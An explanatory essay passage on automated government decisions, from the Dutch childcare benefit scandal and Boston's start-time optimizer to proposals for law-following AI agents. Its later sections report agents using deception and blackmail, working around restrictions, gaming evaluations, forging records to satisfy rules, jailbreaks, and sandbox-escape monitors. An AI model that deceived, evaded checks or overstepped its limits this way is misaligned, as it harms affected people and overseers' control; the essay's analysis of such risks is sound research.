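Van Ettekoven, who led the court's administrative division, attributes the 2011 ruling to the wording of the law and to the abuse of benefits at the time. The court treated the statute as mandatory, which left no room to ask whether a repayment was proportionate. Critics answer that the statute never required this reading and that the judges created it themselves. In October 2019 the court changed its position and made the tax authority consider individual circumstances. According to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*,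 the court later said it regretted changing course too late. If the critics are right, the coded rule was too strict all along, but no programmer could have shown this by checking it against the court's judgments.

The Dutch ombudsman had already warned of the problem in an August 2017 report that criticized the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, according to the Venice Commission (2021), a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in early 2021 as its scale became clear (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

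### The risk model that used nationality

The tax authority also used a model that scored benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked high-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

The algorithm affected whom officials checked, and the repayment rule determined how much a parent then lost, though people often attribute the whole scandal to the algorithm. Suppose officials check 10 percent of foreign applicants and 5 percent of Dutch ones, and find a €200 gap like the mother's in a fifth of the files they check in each group. The average loss per applicant is then 0.10 × 0.20 × €10,800 = €216 for foreign applicants and €108 for Dutch ones. Removing nationality from the model could make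 the two averages equal, but every parent found to have a €200 gap would still owe €10,800. Keeping the model but adopting the proportional rule would reduce the averages to €3.60 and €1.80. That would prevent most of the financial harm, but foreign applicants would still lose twice as much on average.

Officials also did damage that did not depend on the model or the repayment rule. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020), a junior finance minister, apologized to parents and blamed biased methods of fighting fraud, the harsh rules, a lack of humanity and heavy political pressure. Some parents lost the benefit without anyone assessing their case. Others sent in incomplete papers, and nobody asked them for the rest.

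### Victims and compensation in 2026

Of the 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025, the government had recognized 43,753 as victims, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Every recognized parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and 43,301 had received it. The average award was about €40,400. About 14,740 of the recognized parents had failed a quick first check and gained recognition only after a full review that included their own account.

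The number of victims is in dispute. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which concluded that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. Some of the disputed cases involve parents whose benefit had stopped because they did not reply to letters. At first the tax authority could not show that it had sent those letters, but mailing records have since become available. In a letter to parliament that July, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), by then Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. A record of a letter was equally weak evidence in Tennessee, where the state had written to the wrong address. Palmen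 refused to reopen the assessments, and parents will keep the money.

Parents can claim more if their losses were larger than the first payment. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 claims in total. It wants to compensate all these parents by the end of 2027. But the foundation that handles many of the claims was completing only about 300 a month in September and needs to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

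The courts are still deciding what the state owes. On November 25, 2026, the Council of State ruled in a case about parents who suspect that officials wrongly labeled them as acting with intent or gross negligence, a label that could block a repayment plan. Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) explains that if the agency says it found no such label and has no record of a repayment plan, it must show where and how it searched.

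On the same day, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one victim, from whom the tax authority had reclaimed large sums over eight years. The repayment rule had not required anyone to check whether children depended on the money. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the judges held that the benefit rules protected only the mother, as the applicant. But a UN convention obliges the state to weigh the interests of any child affected by a decision, and officials could have foreseen that the repayments would cause the family serious hardship. The court called the case exceptional and said its ruling does not cover every victim's children.

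### Boston's school start times

One school bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Suppose 30 buses serve 90 schools, with 30 schools starting at 7:30, 30 at 8:30 and 30 at 9:30. If the city moves 30 high schools out of the first group so that teenagers can sleep longer, it has to move 30 other schools into that group or buy more buses.

Boston asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to solve this problem for the whole city. They had already written a program for bus routes that let the city run 50 fewer buses. In simplified form, the start-time program had to:

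minimize Σᵢₜ wᵢₜ · xᵢₜ + Σ c(i, t, j, u) · xᵢₜ · xⱼᵤ

Here xᵢₜ equals 1 if school i starts at time t, and wᵢₜ is a penalty for giving that school an unsuitable time, such as 7:30 for a high school. The second sum covers pairs of schools, because bus costs depend on whether school i's time t fits with school j's time u. The program gave each school exactly one time and searched for a good timetable by changing the assignments step by step.

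Boston's chief of school operations told *Sleep Review* that the aims were start times that better suit teenagers' sleep and earlier dismissal for the youngest children. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years. Boston Magazine's *Why Did it Take Boston So Long to Change School Start Times?* reports that about 85 percent of schools would get new times. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27 to about 94 percent.

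The plan would have hurt mainly families with younger children at schools that were to open much earlier. Some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15 and sent children home in the early afternoon. A parent who worked until five would have had to find several more hours of care or change shifts. After angry protests, the city dropped the plan within weeks. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that school leaders wanted more community engagement so that parents would understand the tradeoffs.

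Neither of the stated aims limited how far a single school's time could move. Such a limit would have been easy to write:

|new timeᵢ − old timeᵢ| ≤ 45 minutes for every school i

But in the 90-school example, this limit would have made the whole exchange impossible, since moving a school from 8:30 to 7:30 is a change of an hour. The city would have had to pay for more buses or leave more teenagers with an early start. Parents' working hours would have been harder to protect because they vary from family to family, and the city would have had to ask parents about them first.

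### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies mathematically what happens when an objective includes only some of the things people value. People care about L things, in amounts s₁ to s_L, and the true value of any situation is U(s₁, …, s_L). The system maximizes a different function, which depends on only some of these amounts. A resource limit, C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0, prevents all the amounts from growing at once, and each amount has a minimum.

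Their first theorem shows that if the system settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out is at its floor. If one omitted thing were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

Suppose the invented housing agency has 100 staff hours a week and spends a hours collecting debts and b hours reading debtors' letters. The true value of its work is √a + √b, so each additional hour on either task adds less than the one before. It starts with 20 hours on collection, 60 on letters and 20 unused, for a value of 12.2. Its program counts only collection. The program first assigns the unused hours to collection, and the value rises to 14.1. It then moves hours from letters to collection until collection has all 100, and the value falls to 10.

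The damage stops there because the agency can't spend less than zero hours on letters. The second theorem shows when such losses have no limit. For every level of value, the achievable situations that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that any large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If the floor of an omitted thing is also low enough, the system eventually pushes people's welfare below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition on these sets is both necessary and sufficient for their guarantee of harm.

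These results rest on strong assumptions. More of each thing must always be better for people, and increasing anything must use up resources. The system must keep improving its score toward the best possible, and nobody may change its objective along the way.

In this model, a legal limit raises the floor. If a statute made the agency spend at least 30 hours a week on letters, the program would end with 70 hours on collection and 30 on letters, for a value of 13.8. That is better than the agency's starting point, although letters get exactly the legal minimum.

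Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The first is to hold the omitted things at their present level. With letters fixed at 60 hours, the program can only use the spare time, and the value stays at 14.1. This works only if someone knows what has to be held constant. The second is to let people revise the objective regularly. That can guarantee improvement if the objective includes what people care about most at the time, the system does not waste resources, and it changes things slowly enough for people to react.

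### How closely the theorem fits the three cases

Boston comes closest, with an optimizer, a limited number of buses and an interest in stable family schedules that the program left out. But the program was used for a single decision, and people stopped the plan before it took effect. Nobody measured whether the gain in teenagers' sleep outweighed the burden on other families, so the protests do not prove that the timetable was worse overall. The program's objective also did not reward disrupting a family unless doing so helped with buses or school times.

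The theorem explains little about Ofqual's failure, which came mostly from scarce evidence and a limit that applied only to totals. Ofqual chose, from several candidates, the model that predicted grades most accurately without systematic effects on protected groups, but the model did not optimize a score by taking resources from individual students. It left out each student's own work because no exam had tested it.

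The Dutch repayment rule had no objective to maximize, so the theorem applies to the institution only by analogy. The officials could be described as maximizing recovered money under political pressure while leaving out the welfare of families, and the ruling on the children fits that description. The theorem cannot show that software caused the harm or whether the judges had read the statute correctly.

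### The case for writing the choice down

Writing down an objective can expose a choice that an older process hid. Before Boston's reform, only 27 percent of the city's older students started after 8 a.m., and that schedule also determined who bore the burden of sharing buses. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) argue that school districts without tools to weigh competing objectives fall back on ad hoc methods that can be expensive, unfair and bad for students' health. The new timetable let parents see the tradeoff and object to it. Bertsimas defended the project in K-12 Dive: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

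That defense is partly right. A parent could point to a school's new time and ask why it had changed, which was harder under a timetable that had built up over decades. But most parents saw the plan only after the program had produced it, when they could only accept it or fight it. They would have had more influence if the city had shown them several timetables, such as one with a limit on changes and one without, and the number of buses each would need.

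San Francisco later used a more interactive approach. Delarue and two colleagues built a system that helped the school district change start times at all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, traces the project to his experience in Boston. The project's success fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for revising objectives, but a 2019 state law also required later starts, so San Francisco, unlike Boston, could not keep its old timetable.

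The English case also supports the defense. Ofqual published its method on results day, so critics could see at once how a school's past results and class sizes affected its students' grades. The government reversed the decision four days later. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule appeared in court judgments from 2011 but lasted another eight years. Students in England learned their grades on the same day and could protest together, whereas each Dutch parent received a separate demand and might have thought the mistake was her own.

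## Would AI agents that read the law do better than written constraints?

In every system described so far, someone had to turn the law into coded conditions or formulas before the system could handle any cases. Some legal scholars now propose leaving the law as written and having an AI agent read the statute, apply it to the case and refuse to do anything unlawful. An AI agent here means a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself.

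An agent that reads the law could avoid several errors that rule engines made. If the invented housing agency's file shows that a debtor has moved, the agent could look up the notice requirements and find that a letter to the old address doesn't meet them. After Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may", an agent that read the current text before each cancellation could have noticed that an official now had to decide. But the agency would depend on the agent to interpret the law correctly each time, and to follow that interpretation even when an unlawful step would finish the task.

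### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman". A henchman breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to gain and escape the consequences. It weighs a legal sanction against the gain from breaking the law, as the housing program did with the $500 penalty for skipping notice. A law-following agent serves its principal only in lawful ways. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would code a small set of rules in advance, because computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models have undermined that assumption.

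They worry most about government. An AI agent that breaks the law does not risk prosecution, a lawsuit or disgrace, as a human official does. In their example, a prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the prison pharmacy to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue. The agent is not a "person" under that law, the medical staff acted on a forgery, and some states have almost complete immunity from lawsuits.

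A coded rule might not have helped him. If the pharmacy's software stops a medicine only when the file contains a doctor's order, the forged note meets that condition. An action rule relies on records, so an agent that can write records can create whatever the rule requires. The law-following agent would have to refuse to write the note.

O'Keefe and colleagues would bar agents from high-risk government roles unless tests before deployment show that they follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that agents must obey it even when someone instructs them not to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a government would be wise to refuse to use agents at all, because the public would miss out on faster, cheaper services and officials may need agents of their own to oversee private AI systems.

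O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent run some legal risk, and they think that central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter much more than niche areas. But many of the limits that tax and benefit agencies broke were detailed provisions, such as the rule that a state must check each Medicaid member separately. An agent that obeyed only the most important laws would never forge a note, but it might still cut off a child's insurance by applying the wrong test.

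### Using law to design an agent

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways designers could use law. The most direct is to make the law's content the agent's target, so that the housing agency's agent finds the notice provision and complies with it. The designers must then decide which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law count, how the agent should interpret them, and whether compliance must be certain or only probable. This target changes whenever the legislature amends the statute, but the agent still needs a current copy.

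Designers can also borrow the methods lawyers and judges use when no rule settles a case. To decide whether two letters and a telephone call are "all reasonable efforts", an agent could compare court decisions on similar facts, apply standard principles for interpreting statutes, or consider the provision's purpose. The same methods could help an agent interpret vague instructions from its own developer, such as "respect privacy".

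Finally, designers can copy legal relationships. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, defines how far an employee's authority extends, when she must ask for instructions and when she may delegate work. An AI agent authorized to send reminders but not to decide on waivers would have to refer the woman with the sick son to an official. Of the three approaches, this one protects discretion the most, because it leaves discretionary decisions to officials.

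### Letter, spirit and conflicting laws

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) poses a dilemma about how an agent should interpret the law. An agent that follows the letter of the law may settle on the nearest action the wording permits, as an optimizer does with a coded limit. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out the law's moral and social purpose, which brings back the disagreements about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

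The second half of the dilemma is too strong. A judge who reads a notice requirement for its purpose works from the text, earlier cases and the legislative record, which is a narrower task than deciding what is good for people. But judges with the same materials still disagree. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow the ordinary meaning of the words (textualism) or the aim behind them (purposivism). If the developer makes that choice and the next version of the model reads "reasonable efforts" more narrowly, thousands of people will face a new rule that no legislature or agency adopted.

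A language model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, which Kolt and colleagues warn could make government decisions more arbitrary. If 1,000 people have identical files and the agent misreads the statute in 2 percent of runs, about 20 of them will get the wrong result by chance. A rule engine would treat all 1,000 alike, though a mistake in its code would harm every one of them.

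A government agent usually knows which country's law applies, but it may receive an instruction that conflicts with a statute. In Illinois, an agent that read the federal Medicaid guidance correctly and refused to check by household would have protected children's coverage, but refusing because of a misreading would have blocked a lawful policy. The safer response is to stop and report the conflict to a lawyer, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult lawyers in hard cases. An agency with millions of files can report conflicts this way only if it groups similar ones.

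An agent that obeys the law would also obey harsh laws. Before October 2019, an agent that followed the Dutch court rulings on childcare benefit would have applied the all-or-nothing rule. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They leave less extreme cases open, because agents that choose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law.

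Participants at the 2025 workshop also discussed agents that obey the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they support, and legislatures write some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. This concern applies less to limits on officials, since taxpayers have little reason to resent a tax office that always sends notice before it seizes money.

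### Agents that help to make the law

The proposal assumes that people make the law and agents follow it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that agents will also use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and that they will draft, interpret and enforce law. He thinks humans and agents may reshape the legal order together.

*Legal Alignment* compares the danger to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. If agents influence the rules that govern them, those rules become a weaker check. This can happen without any agent seeking power. Suppose an agency uses separate copies of one language model to draft its regulation on reasonable efforts, apply it and sort the appeals. A misreading shared by all the copies would pass through every stage. One response is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and leave consequential legal decisions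 to people. In this example, a human official could at least decide the appeals.

### Can an optimizer respond to a norm?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that norms cannot govern an agent built by optimization, however much legal skill it has. She mainly criticizes language models trained with human feedback. In that training, people rank a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict the rankings and gives each answer a single score. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers.

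Sarma argues that to respond to norms, a system must treat some boundaries as not tradable for other benefits. It must also be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score best. She argues that a single score makes both impossible. In her example, accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and pleasing the user adds 10. The system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. She also argues that the system never truly stops, because a refusal is just another output with a score.

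The $500 penalty had the same weakness, and Sarma is right that a system can choose to cross a boundary when the gain exceeds the penalty. But a penalty larger than any possible gain leads to the same choices as a hard constraint. Sarma objects that even an infinite penalty is still part of a maximization, which is true of the mechanism but does not change what the system does.

Her argument is stronger against real language models, because nobody writes such a penalty into them. Training gives them a tendency to refuse, and it is hard to know how strong that tendency will be in a new situation. Sarma points to "jailbreaks", prompts worded so that a model does what its training taught it to refuse. A legal limit gives people weak protection if such prompts can get around it.

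New York's action rules are a harder test for her position. The program did not score any levy the rules prohibited, so it could not choose one, however much tax the levy would raise. It could also always take no action. The system as a whole therefore stayed within its limits and could stop, even though one part of it was an optimizer.

Sarma answers that such safeguards are external management. She argues that a filter blocks only the cases on its list, while a norm also covers cases nobody foresaw, and that needing a filter confirms that the optimizer cannot govern itself. She says the same of GRACE, a 2026 design by Jahn and colleagues that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of goals. But she accepts that a system with both kinds of component raises a design question her proof does not settle.

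It makes little difference to a taxpayer which component prevents an unlawful levy. Sarma's point about unforeseen cases matters more. New York could exclude levies that lacked a warrant, but it could not list every levy that would be disproportionate to a debtor's situation.

Removing actions is also harder when the system is an agent. New York's optimizer picked from a fixed list, but an agent with a browser, an email account and access to files has no such list. If programmers disable its levy command, it might still write to the debtor's bank. Programmers can instead permit only named actions, such as drafting a letter or referring a case to an official. This confines the agent better, but each action they add to make it more useful may also give it another way around a limit.

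### Evidence on how agents behave

Language models have become much better at legal work. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than its older GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These scores measure legal skill, which does not guarantee that a model will follow the law.

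Tests of conduct are less developed. According to Kolt and colleagues, existing benchmarks of legal compliance cover narrow areas, such as the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a model engaged in insider trading. Hernandez Delgado cites 2025 experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which agents used deception and blackmail without being prompted to do harm, and often did so despite explicit prohibitions.

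In October 2026 Anthropic described unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some government sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The account doesn't include a rate of lawbreaking, but it is relevant to the proposal because an agent that works around other restrictions may do the same with legal ones.

Microsoft's draft code for its models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In optimization terms, failing is always in the permitted set, as taking no action was in New York. A benefit agency would need a further rule, because it may owe the applicant a decision by a fixed date. If the agent simply stops, the agency may break the law by missing that date, so the agent has to hand the file to an official in time.

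These findings also affect the plan to test agents before a government uses them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen test cases without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). In a program that decides a million cases a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations a year. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. Hernandez Delgado doubts this because experiments have shown that models can recognize an evaluation and change their behavior to pass it. She calls the result "performative compliance" and recommends monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do.

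### What the law lets an agent decide

Officials have talked about automating a lot of government work. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a US official who told the *Washington Post* in February 2025 that "everything that can be machine-automated will be." They also cite a British plan, reported the next month, for AI to take over some of civil servants' work. These are statements of intent and don't give any agent the power to decide anything.

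The law already restricts that power in some countries. Germany's Section 35a rules out full automation of decisions that involve discretion or vague conditions. An agent that interprets language would have its greatest advantage over a rule engine in those decisions. A German authority could have an agent summarize a hardship request and suggest an answer, but an official would have to decide.

France's conditions would be difficult to meet with a commercial language model. An agency that relied on the model alone could not let a supplier replace the model without the agency's consent. The duty to explain each decision would be harder to meet. A language model can produce a fluent explanation on request, but Kolt and colleagues caution that current methods often fail to identify the real reasons for a model's output. They add that prominent US and EU regulations do not yet require tests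 of whether an AI system follows the law, before or after deployment.

### A model that interprets and code that blocks

In some designs, which Kolt and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, a language model turns letters and other unstructured text into facts, and a logic program applies coded rules to those facts. They present this as a promising line of research but say experiments still have to show whether it is reliable.

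A related technique, the argument graph, sets out each step from the facts to a legal conclusion so that a computer can check the logic. Researchers have used it to analyze US trade secret law and the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues. Researchers are still working on combining these graphs with language models.

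AI companies use a simpler combination to contain their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works like an action rule, but it uses trained judgment instead of looking up the answer in a file, so it can miss an attempt or block a harmless action.

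Anthropic also ran monitors over records of recent internal tests. In tests that used its sandbox, a sealed-off environment, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited setup faults, although none of these led to a breach of an outside system. A block can therefore fail because someone configured it wrongly, even if no model breaks through it.

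The housing agency could combine the two methods. Its program proposes 1,000 recoveries, of which 50 would be unlawful. Coded rules about notice and dates block 40 of these. A language model then reads the remaining files. It may refer a case to an official, but it may not lift a coded block. If it refers 7 of the other 10 unlawful recoveries and 19 of the 950 lawful ones, officials have 26 files to read, and 3 unlawful recoveries go through. If the model could also lift coded blocks, and wrongly lifted 4 of the 40, the number of unlawful recoveries that go through would rise to 7.

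This arrangement depends on who records the facts that the rules check. If the agent that collects the money also records whether notice arrived, it can satisfy the rule with a false entry, much as the prison warden did with the forged note. The agency could take delivery dates directly from the postal service, not reward the checking model for money recovered, and allow only officials to record that they have considered a debtor's hardship.
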